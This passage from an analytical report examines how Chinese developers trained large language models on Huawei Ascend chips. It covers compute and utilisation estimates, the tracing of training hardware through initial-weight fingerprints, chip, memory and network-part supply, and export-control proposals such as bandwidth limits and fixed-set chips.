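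Huawei claims over 50% utilisation for the dense model but only 30% for the mixture of experts, which ran on about 6,000 chips. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026) uses the 30% figure as its benchmark for large Ascend runs. The links between servers probably account for part of the difference, because on clusters older than CloudMatrix 384 much of the traffic between experts has to leave the server. The experts also use smaller matrices, which keep a chip less busy.

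Other announcements are weaker evidence about large-scale training. Zhipu, a Beijing AI developer, said in January 2026 that it had trained its image generator GLM-Image entirely on Ascend chips, but GLM-Image is much smaller than these language models. Ant Group reported in 2025 that it had trained Ling-Plus, a mixture-of-experts model with 290 billion weights, without top-end Nvidia chips, but it did not name the accelerators it used.

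Some demonstrations on Ascend hardware cover only a small part of training. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes fine-tuning DeepSeek-V4-Flash on eight servers of Ascend 910Cs. The job finished all 800 steps without an invalid result, but it processed at most 840 million tokens, and a full training run can use 40,000 times as many. The largest test by Sun and colleagues used a model with 505 billion weights and measured only training speed. At the rate they reached on one supernode, training on 10 trillion tokens would take about nine months.

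### LongCat-2.0

The largest cluster of Chinese accelerators behind a published model belongs to the food-delivery company Meituan, which released LongCat-2.0 on 30 June 2026. The South China Morning Post called it China's biggest model trained on local chips (Shen, 2026, *Meituan debuts China's biggest AI model trained on local chips*). The model has 1.6 trillion weights and uses about 48 billion per token on average. According to its Hugging Face page, Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*, training covered more than 35 trillion tokens and took "millions of accelerator-days". Meituan says no fault ever forced it to return to an earlier version. By the usual formula, the run took about 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations.

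Meituan says it used more than 50,000 domestic chips, but it has not named their maker. Its engineers mention Huawei's communication library HCCL, so most commentators assume the chips are Huawei Ascends, though they disagree about which one. *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* (xyzlabs) reports that many people infer 910Cs. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham rule out the 910C because it has 128 GB of memory, and Meituan said its accelerators had less than the H800's 80 GB. They think a chip like the 910B, with 64 GB, is more likely.

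That argument depends on how Meituan counts. A 910C consists of two dies with 64 GB each, and software treats each die as a separate device. *SLAI T-Rex* lists 128 "910C NPUs" in eight servers, or 16 per server. A CloudMatrix 384 server holds only eight 910Cs, so the paper seems to count dies. If Meituan did the same, its 50,000 chips could be 25,000 910Cs. The network also suggests 910Cs. Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), a summary of Meituan's account, describes supernodes of up to 48 machines, the same as the number of servers in a CloudMatrix 384.

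Meituan has not published its utilisation, but its training speed allows an estimate. *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布* (杨, 2026) reports a steady rate of more than 1 trillion tokens a day. Processing 1 trillion tokens a day with 48 billion active weights requires 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, or 67 teraFLOP/s for each of 50,000 chips. That is about 18% of the peak of a 910B, or of one die of a 910C. It would be 9% if Meituan had 50,000 complete 910Cs. Utilisation would be somewhat higher if the daily rate was well above 1 trillion tokens.

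By the same formula, each H800 in DeepSeek's 2024 run sustained about 342 teraFLOP/s, five times as much as each of Meituan's chips. An H800 has only 2.6 times the peak speed of a 910B, so the remaining factor of about two comes from the lower utilisation of Meituan's chips. DeepSeek's use of 8-bit arithmetic explains part of that factor.

Tech Buzz China and Cunningham reach a similar total by assuming instead that the chips ran at 30% utilisation but lost time to failures, restarts and communication delays. They estimate 1.7 million accelerator-days, or 33 days on 50,000 chips. If the rate that 杨 reports leaves out interruptions, as the word "steady" suggests, the chips were slow even while they were working. Without a log of the run, outsiders cannot tell how much time Meituan lost to slow steps and how much to interruptions.

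Meituan adapted the model and the cluster to its hardware. Memory was the main bottleneck, so the software moved data out of the accelerators when they ran short and recalculated some results instead of storing them. The model replaces some computation with lookups in a table of 135 billion weights that represents short sequences of tokens. To hold this table, Meituan added a sixth way of dividing the work between chips. A form of Ethernet called RoCE connects the supernodes, and Tabbit reports that this layout raised training speed by about 30%.

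All of these figures come from Meituan and are consistent with one another, but nobody outside the company has verified them. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham report that independent benchmarks place LongCat-2.0 near Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well below the leading models. In Meituan's tests, it scored 59.5 on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro, slightly above GPT-5.5's 58.6 but almost ten points below Claude Opus 4.8. Training on weaker chips can therefore produce a useful model, but it is unclear from these scores how much of the gap with the leading models comes from the hardware.

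The table compares the runs with three on Nvidia chips. The last column compares each run with Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI trained in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and developers have probably exceeded that since. For the other runs, the table counts six operations per token for each weight used, which leaves out part of the attention calculation.

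| Model | Accelerators | Weights used per token | Training tokens | Operations | Share of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeleChat2 115B | 8,000 Ascends | 115 billion | 10 trillion | 6.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.4% |
| Pangu Ultra | 8,192 Ascends | 135 billion | 13.2 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1% |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | About 6,000 Ascends | 39 billion | Up to 20 trillion (assumed) | Under 5 × 10²⁴ | Under 1% |
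| LongCat-2.0 | Over 50,000 domestic chips | 48 billion | Over 35 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 Nvidia H800s | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.7% |
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 Nvidia H100s | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 7.6% |
| Grok 4 | Nvidia chips | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 5 × 10²⁶ | 100% |

LongCat-2.0 used six times as many accelerators as Pangu Ultra for about the same amount of computation, so the larger cluster probably shortened the training run. The record is also incomplete because developers often don't disclose their hardware. For over 40% of the models examined in Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed*, there was no indication of which chips the developers had used.

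### Why running a finished model is easier

A developer can replace fast chips with slow ones much more easily for inference, which means running a finished model, than for training. In training, all the chips have to combine their results for every batch, but for inference a developer can run many separate copies of the model. Each copy needs fast links among its own chips, but it can fit in one supernode, and supernodes don't have to wait for each other. If one fails, the rest keep answering users. Generating text also depends more on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic speed, and Chinese chips lag less there. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that Nvidia's GB300 has about twice the memory bandwidth of an Ascend 950DT and five times its arithmetic speed. In their model, one GB300 does the work of about three 950DTs in inference and eight to ten in training.

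Some later stages of training are closer to inference. In reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights according to how well the model's answers score, most of the computing goes into generating those answers, and copies of the model can do this independently. Fine-tuning all the weights is more like the initial training (pre-training), because the chips have to exchange updates at every step. Since these later stages also count as training, a developer can truthfully say that it trained a model on Ascend chips even if Nvidia chips did most of the computing.

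### DeepSeek and the Ascend chips

In August 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing unnamed people, reported that DeepSeek had tried to train R2, the planned successor to its reasoning model R1, on Huawei's Ascend chips after Chinese officials encouraged it to use them. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascends for inference. Industry insiders told the newspaper that Chinese chips were less stable than Nvidia's, with slower links between them and weaker software.

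The report is plausible, but it gives no measurements that would separate these three problems. Earlier, in July 2025, Blablová and Rahman had noted unconfirmed social media posts claiming the opposite, that DeepSeek had trained R2 on 910Bs.

DeepSeek released a preview of its next main model, V4, on 24 April 2026 and said it had optimised the model for Ascend chips. Huawei announced that its Ascend 950 systems would support V4, but Tech Buzz China and Cunningham point out that the statement did not specify which stage they would support. Reuters later reported that some of the training was done on Ascend chips.

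According to a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng told investors in July 2026 that the company had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham calculate that such a fleet could realistically process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day with the smaller V4-Flash, or 3.1 to 4.8 trillion with the larger V4-Pro. They estimate demand for DeepSeek's paid services at 3 to 10 trillion. The fleet could therefore handle much of the company's inference and reinforcement learning, but this does not show that DeepSeek used it for pre-training.

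In February, before V4's release, a senior American official said that DeepSeek had trained its coming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). The official did not say how the government knew this, and expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of the chips before releasing the model.

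### Finding a chip's traces in the weights

Some signs apparently remained. On 12 November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the research group Unemployment Labs, published an analysis of the weights that Chinese developers had released. This is the research that Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, mentioned later that month in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*. Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* and Fakti.bg's *AI’s “DNA” reveals China’s secrets* describe how the method works:

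1. Before training starts, software fills the model with random numbers. It often uses an algorithm called Philox, which always produces the same numbers from the same starting value, or seed.
2. A GPU divides this job among its streaming multiprocessors. The number of multiprocessors therefore affects which random number ends up in which weight.
3. Training changes the weights, but traces of the original numbers can survive in parts of the model.
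4. DePue recovered these traces and searched about 6 trillion combinations of seeds and hardware configurations for one that reproduced them.
5. For some models he then generated the numbers again on a physical chip and compared them with the released weights.

Chips with different numbers of multiprocessors leave different patterns. The B200 and B300 have 148, and the versions in Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems have 152. The H100, H800 and H200 leave the same pattern, so the method cannot show whether a developer used the export version of that generation.

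| Model | Developer | Matching chips |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | B200 or B300 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | GB200 or GB300 |
| Kimi K3 and K3.1-Pro | Moonshot AI | GB200 or GB300 |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | B200 or B300 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | Ant Group | GB200 or GB300 |

The evidence for a match is strong. A B300 reproduced 445 complete rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's original weights bit for bit, while an H100 did not. DePue also tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it was right every time.

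But the match identifies only the chip that generated the first random numbers. In principle, a developer could generate those numbers on one Blackwell and train the model on Ascends, but this would mean moving the untrained model from one software system to another for no obvious benefit. More realistically, a developer could pre-train on Blackwells and use Ascends for later stages, which would fit everything that DeepSeek and Huawei have said about V4. Fernholz also notes in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models* that the findings do not prove that a company broke the law, because the chips may have been in a data centre abroad.

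The same method could test Meituan's claim, since the weights of LongCat-2.0 are public. A match with an Nvidia chip would seriously undermine the claim. Finding no match would be weaker evidence in its favor, because the traces may not have survived.

### Kimi K3 and the servers in Thailand

DePue's findings about Kimi K3 agree with a US government account. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released the model in 2026. It has 2.8 trillion weights and uses 104 billion for each token. Fernholz reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, said Moonshot had used Nvidia chips that were under an export ban, citing US intelligence. According to Fedasiuk, the White House stated in autumn 2026 that Moonshot had trained K3 on GB300 servers in Thailand. DePue reproduced K3's original numbers on a rented GB200, which has the same number of multiprocessors as a GB300. His test therefore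 supports the statement about the type of chip but doesn't show whether the servers were in Thailand.

Moonshot has not disclosed how much text it used to train K3. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham assume 35 trillion tokens, the same number as for LongCat-2.0, and estimate that training took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, more than twice LongCat's total. DePue estimates that training K3 took thousands of Blackwell GPUs two to three months. He puts the cost of some clusters in his study at $200 million to $300 million, which would buy 2,900 to 4,300 chips at about $70,000 per GPU.

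These estimates are consistent, since 4,000 GB300s running at 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision would complete 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations in about ten weeks. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham calculate that doing the same computation in 90 days would take about 27,000 Ascend 950DTs. Without Nvidia hardware, Moonshot would have needed to obtain and connect many times more chips.

### Why most developers stayed with Nvidia

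Access to Nvidia chips best explains the pattern. Huawei and iFlytek have been on the US Entity List since 2019, and Zhipu since January 2025, so all three had particular difficulty buying American hardware. China Telecom is owned by the state, which wants to promote domestic chips. DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant could apparently still get Blackwells. Ant trained Ling-Plus without top-end Nvidia chips in 2025, but its newer Ling-3.1-flash matches a GB200 or GB300. The main exception is Meituan, which is not on the Entity List. Blablová and Rahman report that ByteDance and Tencent planned to keep their Nvidia chips for training and use Huawei's for inference.

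Developers could easily get access to Nvidia chips by renting them abroad. Fernholz cites an Epoch AI estimate that Malaysia imported 275,000 Nvidia accelerators in 2024 and 2025, and K3 may have needed only about 4,000. The US rule of November 2026 requires a licence for most rented clusters of that size, so developers have a stronger reason to train on Ascends.

A company can also be limited by how many Ascends it has. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham's estimate for K3 amounts to about 2.4 million chip-days on Ascend 950DTs. Such a run would occupy all 16,000 of DeepSeek's chips for about five months, leaving no Ascends to serve users. The final run may also account for only a fifth or less of the computing that a new model requires, because developers first test designs and training data on smaller models. Meituan's 50,000 chips show that a large company can assemble enough for a run of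 10²⁵ operations, but not that several companies could do so at the same time.

Slow links probably made training less efficient but not impossible. Dense models such as TeleChat2 and Pangu Ultra can keep most of their heaviest traffic inside a server. Mixture-of-experts models depend more on the wider network, but Meituan's gain of about 30% from its supernode layout suggests that a slower network would not by itself have made the run fail. That figure comes from the company and covers one cluster, and a model with more traffic between experts might lose more efficiency on slow links.

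Software and reliability seem to have mattered more. 杨 reports that Meituan increased utilisation by a factor of 1.5 through better scheduling, memory use and control of the chips' cores. It also reduced the daily failure rate by more than 70% by handling HCCL errors and recovering from faults automatically. Meituan did not publish the starting values, so the final failure rate is unknown. These gains came without faster chips or links. The R2 account also describes a run that failed even though DeepSeek had capable engineers and help from the manufacturer. Blablová and Rahman report that Huawei also sent teams to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to adapt their programs, which suggests such difficulties were common.

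Meituan's engineers had to solve many of these problems themselves. They wrote routines that always give the same result for the same input, so they could tell a hardware fault from ordinary variation, and they checked memory for flipped bits. Such work takes time that a company with access to Nvidia chips can spend on the model. Once one team shares a fix, though, others can benefit from it. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham think 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950-class chips, available for much of a year, could support a development programme on the scale of K3, provided the developer designs the model around Huawei's memory, network and software.

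## The supply of chips, memory and network parts, and proposals to control it

Whether several Chinese companies could run development programmes on the scale of Kimi K3 at the same time depends on how many chips Huawei can make. Huawei's production is limited by SMIC's output of logic dies, a shrinking stock of dies from TSMC, and the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

### Logic dies from SMIC

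The number of working dies on a wafer depends heavily on die size. If defects are spread at random with density D, the yield for a die of area A is roughly

**yield = e^(−D × A)**

Epoch AI assumes for illustration that 70% of the dies for a 137 mm² Huawei phone processor work. At the same defect density, an estimated 18% of the 665 mm² dies for the Ascend 910C would work, and 35% of the 400 mm² dies for the Ascend 950. A 300 mm wafer has room for about 80 of the larger dies or 143 of the smaller ones, and each chip uses two dies. One wafer would therefore produce enough working dies for about seven 910Cs or 25 Ascend 950s. Each 950 is a third slower than a 910C, but a wafer of 950s would provide about 2.4 times as much computing power as a wafer of 910Cs.

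Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes 1.07 million Ascend 950s. If a fifth of the chips fail during packaging, SMIC needs about 4,400 wafers a month to supply them. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, forecasts that SMIC will produce 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 on processes of 7 nanometres and below, of which Huawei would need about 7%. But Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports a plan to increase 7- and 5-nanometre output fivefold over two years, to 100,000 wafers a month. That implies a starting point of about 20,000, of which Huawei would need 22%.

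In ChinaTalk's *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right*, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel argues that SMIC could produce millions of Ascends even at a 20% yield. At that yield, 20,000 wafers a month would indeed give 3.4 million Ascend 950s a year before packaging losses, if SMIC made nothing else on those lines.

But SMIC has other customers. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) calls SMIC's capacity a more immediate constraint than the ability to design chips. SMIC used 93.7% of its total capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and told customers to expect higher prices (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). In November, its co-chief executive Zhao Haijun said the industry expects a severe capacity shortage from 2027 until at least mid-2028 (Global Times, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic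 chip substitution accelerates*). These statements cover all of SMIC's business, much of it in older chips, so they don't show how scarce 7-nanometre wafers are. The shortage probably affects Huawei's smaller rivals more than Huawei, which can outbid them and has strong state support.

### The dies that TSMC made

Much of Huawei's recent chip output came from a stock of dies that it cannot legally replace. TSMC made about 2.9 million Ascend dies for companies acting on Huawei's behalf, despite the export controls. In April 2025 Patel and colleagues calculated that this was enough dies for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. By September SemiAnalysis expected the stock to run out within nine months.

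SemiAnalysis changed its view of how much this stock mattered. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) described the TSMC supply as relatively small compared with SMIC's own production of Ascends. A year later, Patel and colleagues wrote that Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower without it. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, suggests that TSMC may have made most or even all of the dies in Huawei's 910Bs and 910Cs. McGuire infers this from the fact that Huawei's first chips for 2026 are slower than the 910C.

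### High-bandwidth memory

A 910C uses eight 16 GB stacks of HBM, and the smaller version of the Ascend 950DT uses four 24 GB stacks. BIS announced controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 but did not require full compliance until the end of the month. Patel and colleagues found that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in the meantime. Earlier deliveries and other suppliers brought China's total to 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs.

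The same study predicted that Huawei could not make even 1 million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. It expected the Chinese memory maker CXMT to produce about 2 million stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Epoch AI now puts Huawei's 2026 output at 1.5 million chips:

| Chip | Source of its memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, possibly from CXMT | 750,000 |
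| Ascend 910C | Remaining foreign stock and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The SemiAnalysis forecast was close for chips with domestic HBM. It was too low overall mainly because half of Huawei's chips use slower memory, which SemiAnalysis had considered unsuitable for leading models. The 950PR, which Huawei designed for processing users' prompts, reads its memory at 1,600 GB/s, half the 910C's rate. Without the 950PR, Huawei's output is 750,000 chips, slightly less than the 800,000 that Epoch AI estimates for 2025. So Huawei seems to have made no more chips with fast memory than the year before.

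Parts of this estimate are uncertain. Epoch AI inferred the smuggled quantity from unusually high revenue at two Samsung distributors and calls the result speculative. It also inferred the 950PR's memory type from the chip's bandwidth and a purported photograph. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, however, lists a 950PR card with 112 GB of HBM. Huawei designs its own memory and has not said who makes it.

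The figure of 240,000 chips with domestic HBM may be too high. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that no Chinese manufacturer could yet make HBM in volume. CXMT has sent samples of HBM3E, a recent generation, to several chip designers, but only 20% to 30% of its output works, compared with about 70% at the South Korean maker SK hynix. CXMT therefore needs 2.3 to 3.5 times as many wafers as SK hynix to make the same number of stacks. XMC began building a production line in early 2024, but nobody has confirmed that it makes any HBM.

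Prices also suggest a shortage. The price of the 950PR has reportedly risen by about 20%, and Inc. Russia reports that Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, citing a lack of components.

### Estimates of Huawei's total output

| Estimate | Huawei chips in 2025 | Huawei chips in 2026 | Share of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | Under 3% |
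| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4% to 5% |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 805,000 | About 300,000, with domestic HBM only | Not given |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | Under 4% |

After the US government announced in December 2025 that it would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, McGuire argued that Huawei would remain far behind Nvidia even with unrealistically high production. For this high case, he assumed that Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, which he took to be twice the highest public estimate. But SemiAnalysis had already published almost exactly that number, and Epoch AI has since arrived at it too. His high case was therefore realistic for 2025, but this hardly changes his conclusion. Even in that case, Huawei's computing power falls to 2% of Nvidia's in 2027, because Nvidia's chips improve faster.

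Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will sell 5.9 million chips in 2026 with the computing power of 23 million H100s, compared with 880,000 for Huawei. It expects Huawei to produce the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2028 if it uses only Chinese HBM, or about 1% of Nvidia's output. This projection assumes that CXMT increases its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 at the end of 2028, and that Huawei gets 65% to 75% of that supply.

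Memory supply accounts for most of the gap in 2026, but by 2028 computing power per gigabyte matters almost as much. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers can provide to Huawei and delivers 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, which multiplies to a total gap of about 200 times. By 2028 the memory gap shrinks to 11 times, but Nvidia delivers 9 times as much computing power per gigabyte, so the total gap is still about 100 times. More memory would then help Huawei less unless its chips also became faster.

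Even large-scale smuggling of HBM would leave Huawei far behind Nvidia. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it could get from Chinese makers, its output would reach about 11% of Nvidia's. The memory would cost more than $40 billion, and Epoch AI considers the scenario implausible. In a more optimistic scenario for domestic production, Huawei makes the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, which is still less than a fifth of what Nvidia may produce in 2028.

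In 2024, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis argued that China already had enough imported and domestic chips to build the world's largest training cluster. The largest American clusters then had about 100,000 GPUs, and the largest known Chinese ones had about a third as many. SemiAnalysis thought China could overtake the United States in less than a year by concentrating its chips, because it could quickly redirect power from aluminium smelters to data centres.

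Their claim about the number of chips was plausible. SemiAnalysis later counted 507,000 Ascend chips shipped by Huawei in 2024, mostly 910Bs. If all were 910Bs, they would equal about 190,000 H100s. Blablová and Rahman calculated in 2025 that Huawei's chips could in theory complete about 10²⁸ operations in a year, many times more than any known training run had used. But they noted that dozens of developers shared these chips, used many of them to run finished models, and had got poor utilisation from them in large clusters.

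China could build a very large cluster even if Huawei's output is only a small fraction of Nvidia's, because Nvidia supplies customers around the world, while a government could in principle direct most of Huawei's output to one developer. Huawei's total output matters more for how many companies can train large models at once and how many users they can then serve.

### Matching the Colossus cluster

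McGuire's analysis provides a useful target in xAI's Colossus in Memphis, which was the largest AI data centre in operation when he wrote, with the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s. The table compares Colossus with Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output. The last column assumes 40% utilisation for Nvidia chips and 25% for Ascends, the illustrative figures used earlier.

| Chips used | Number needed to match peak speed | Share of Huawei's 2026 output | Share at lower utilisation |
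|---|---|---|---|
| The full 2026 mix | 469,000 | 31% | 50% |
| Only chips with fast memory | 422,000 | 56% | 90% |
| Only Ascend 910Cs | 362,000 | 84% | 135% |
| Only Ascend 950DTs | 544,000 | 170% | 272% |

So Huawei could supply one such cluster, but it would need half to nearly all of a suitable year's production. Other buyers would have to wait, and xAI and its competitors were already building larger sites. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia to run its models. This would be the biggest Ascend installation with a reported size, but it would have about 29% of Colossus's peak speed and would take half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

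A cluster of 362,000 910Cs would also need 942 CloudMatrix 384 systems, with about 6.5 million optical transceivers and more than 400,000 switch chips.

### Who makes the network parts

Chinese companies can make or replace most of these parts, but a few depend on Western designs or on TSMC.

| Part | Important makers | What China can replace | Limits on supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical transceivers | Innolight, Eoptolink, Coherent | Almost everything | High demand worldwide |
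| Lasers | Lumentum, Coherent, Broadcom, Mitsubishi Electric | Simpler lasers, but few of the fastest | Reported shortage of indium phosphide |
| Signal processors | Broadcom, Marvell | Few at the highest speeds, but some modules do without them | Dependence on a few foreign designers |
| Switch chips | Broadcom, Nvidia, Huawei | Huawei designs its own | Access to an advanced foundry |
| Network cards | Nvidia, Broadcom, Huawei | Huawei has its own | No clear evidence of a shortage |

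Seven of the ten largest transceiver suppliers are Chinese, and together they have over 60% of the world market, according to figures from the research firm LightCounting in Global Times' *US reported plan to ban Chinese optical transceiver imports may raise costs*. Tom's Hardware's *FCC proposes import ban on Chinese optical transceivers* puts the Chinese share of manufacturing capacity at about 56%. The largest supplier, Innolight, is Chinese. At an illustrative price of $1,000 each, the 6.5 million transceivers for a Colossus-sized cluster would cost $6.5 billion. The chairman of the Chinese supplier Huagong Tech expects worldwide sales of 1.6-terabit modules alone to exceed $30 billion in 2026. Export orders for optical modules already extend to 2028, so Chinese developers have to compete with American ones for modules made in China.

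The United States depends on China for optical transceivers more than China depends on the United States. The Federal Communications Commission is drafting a ban on imports of new Chinese transceiver models. Li (2026) warns in *US optical transceiver ban risks slowing AI data center build-out* that GPUs could go unused if the ban takes effect before Western suppliers have enough capacity. *What Washington risks by tightening tech curbs on China?* (Global Times, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Microsoft and other companies have urged the government to drop the plan. The ban would not restrict sales to China, and it might help Chinese developers by leaving local suppliers with more capacity to serve them.

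**Lasers and signal processors.** Quinn's *China, the FCC, and the Logic of Transceivers* finds that Chinese companies lead in finished transceiver modules but rely on Western suppliers for parts inside them, while China controls many of the basic materials. The lasers use indium phosphide because silicon gives off energy mostly as heat instead of light. Tom's Hardware's *How optical interconnects and silicon photonics emerged as AI's next hot commodity* reports warnings of an indium phosphide shortage and says that Nvidia has committed $4 billion to Coherent and Lumentum to secure its own supply.

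Better designs reduce this dependence. Many modules need one laser per data lane. Silicon photonics builds most of the optical parts into a silicon chip, and several lanes can share a laser. Linear-drive modules, such as those in CloudMatrix 384, leave out the signal processor. With these designs and its planned near-packaged optics, Huawei still needs lasers, but fewer of the parts that only Western companies make well.

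Huawei's position is weaker in switch chips. If each second-level switch contains one chip, a CloudMatrix 384 has 448 switch chips for its 384 accelerators. Patel and colleagues believe that TSMC makes these chips for Huawei through shell companies and that Huawei is stockpiling them, but they give no direct evidence. Because Huawei is on the Entity List, TSMC cannot supply it openly without a licence.

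Making switch chips at SMIC would leave fewer wafers for accelerators. Huawei hasn't published the size of its switch chips. If each were as large as one die of an Ascend 950, a system of 384 of these accelerators with the same network would need 58% more silicon than the accelerators alone. Older manufacturing processes are easier to use for switches than for accelerators, but the switches would use more power or have fewer ports.

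The larger Atlas 950 design may reflect this difficulty. Epoch AI argues that Huawei cannot build a network in which thousands of chips all exchange data at full speed. The original plan therefore grouped 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the full system. The advertised 1,000 GB/s in each direction is the rate at which a chip can send data into the network. The rate between distant chips may be much lower, but Huawei has not published measurements of it.

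DeepSeek's 2024 cluster had a 400-gigabit Nvidia network card for every H800 chip, so the company could evidently buy enough for 2,048 chips. Huawei has its own cards, and its own links within a supernode. US rules still restrict American cards for supercomputers and for Huawei, but no published account describes a Chinese training run that stopped for lack of network cards.

Supply limits on network parts therefore seem to matter much less than those on HBM. They could matter more if Huawei used up its stock of switch chips and had to order replacements from SMIC, especially if Chinese memory makers also eased the HBM shortage.

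### Controlling network parts

Export controls on network parts would be most effective for those to which China has few alternatives, such as the fastest signal processors and lasers. Because fan-out multiplies the number of links, even a modest shortage of these parts could delay a large cluster. Few companies make them, so regulators would also have few exporters to monitor.

The main difficulty is that Chinese manufacturers put the same parts into transceivers for American data centres, so a licence rule would have to separate modules for export from identical ones that stay in China. The United States is the largest foreign customer for Chinese photonics. Linear-drive modules would also let Chinese developers avoid signal processors in many links. Developers could instead combine several slower links, though this would use more power and cause more failures. China could respond to controls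 by withholding materials such as indium phosphide, for which it has required export licences since February 2025.

A narrower control would focus on foundries. Patel and colleagues argue that existing checks on TSMC's customers are insufficient, since they think Huawei has obtained both switch chips and server processors from TSMC despite these checks. Stricter checks would not affect ordinary telecommunications equipment already on sale, and they would force Huawei to choose between making switch chips and accelerators at SMIC. BIS moved in this direction in November 2026, when it tightened the rules for Chinese chip designers. But a foundry would have to recognise a Huawei design submitted through a new shell company, and any existing stock of chips would delay the effect.

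### A bandwidth limit for chips

Another option is to bring back a limit on chip-to-chip bandwidth, this time in addition to the limits on speed and density. The strongest argument for it is the H20, a slow chip with fast links. The US government's letter of April 2025 already covers such links, but it binds only Nvidia. Under a public limit, every company would face the same standard, and designers would know in advance what they may sell.

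BIS dropped its old test because bandwidth alone was a poor indicator of how well a chip could train AI models. Under that test, even a chip as fast as the H800 was exempt because its bandwidth was low. An additional limit on slow chips would not exempt fast ones.

A limit on interconnect bandwidth would have to be very low to make a difference. In the worked example, raising the H20's communication ratio from 0.03 to the H100's 0.17 would require cutting its total bandwidth from 900 to about 135 GB/s, only slightly more than an H800's connection to its server alone provides. A limit that low would also affect ordinary server chips, and developers could still keep tensor groups small and train more replicas. A less strict limit would mainly slow down large mixture-of-experts models.

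The rule would also not directly affect Huawei's chips. It could only influence which foreign chips Chinese developers can buy instead.

### Chips that connect only within a fixed group

In *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues (2024) at the American research organisation RAND proposed a more direct approach, the "fixed set". A manufacturer would build AI chips to communicate at high speed only with a small, predetermined group of others. Each chip could identify its permitted partners cryptographically and restrict its connections with everything else. Buyers could then run finished models and train small ones, but could not join thousands of chips into one cluster. BIS had asked in 2023 for technical ideas that might justify exempting some chips from export controls.

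The proposal addresses the number of linked chips, which limits on individual chips do not restrict. Its effect depends on the size of the linked set. The table is based on the assumptions that each H200 sustains 400 teraFLOP/s and that training takes 16 bytes of memory per weight.

| Chips in a set | Largest model that fits in one set | Sets needed for 10²⁵ operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 70 billion weights | About 400 |
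| 72 | 630 billion weights | About 45 |
| 144 | 1.3 trillion weights | About 22 |

A developer would have to combine about 400 sets of eight chips through a method such as DiLoCo, which lost quality with 128 groups in tests on small models. If each set had 144 chips, about 22 would be enough, much closer to the numbers that have worked well. But DeepSeek has spread its model's experts over 144 chips to serve users efficiently, so a set small enough to prevent large training runs would also make the chips less attractive for running the largest models.

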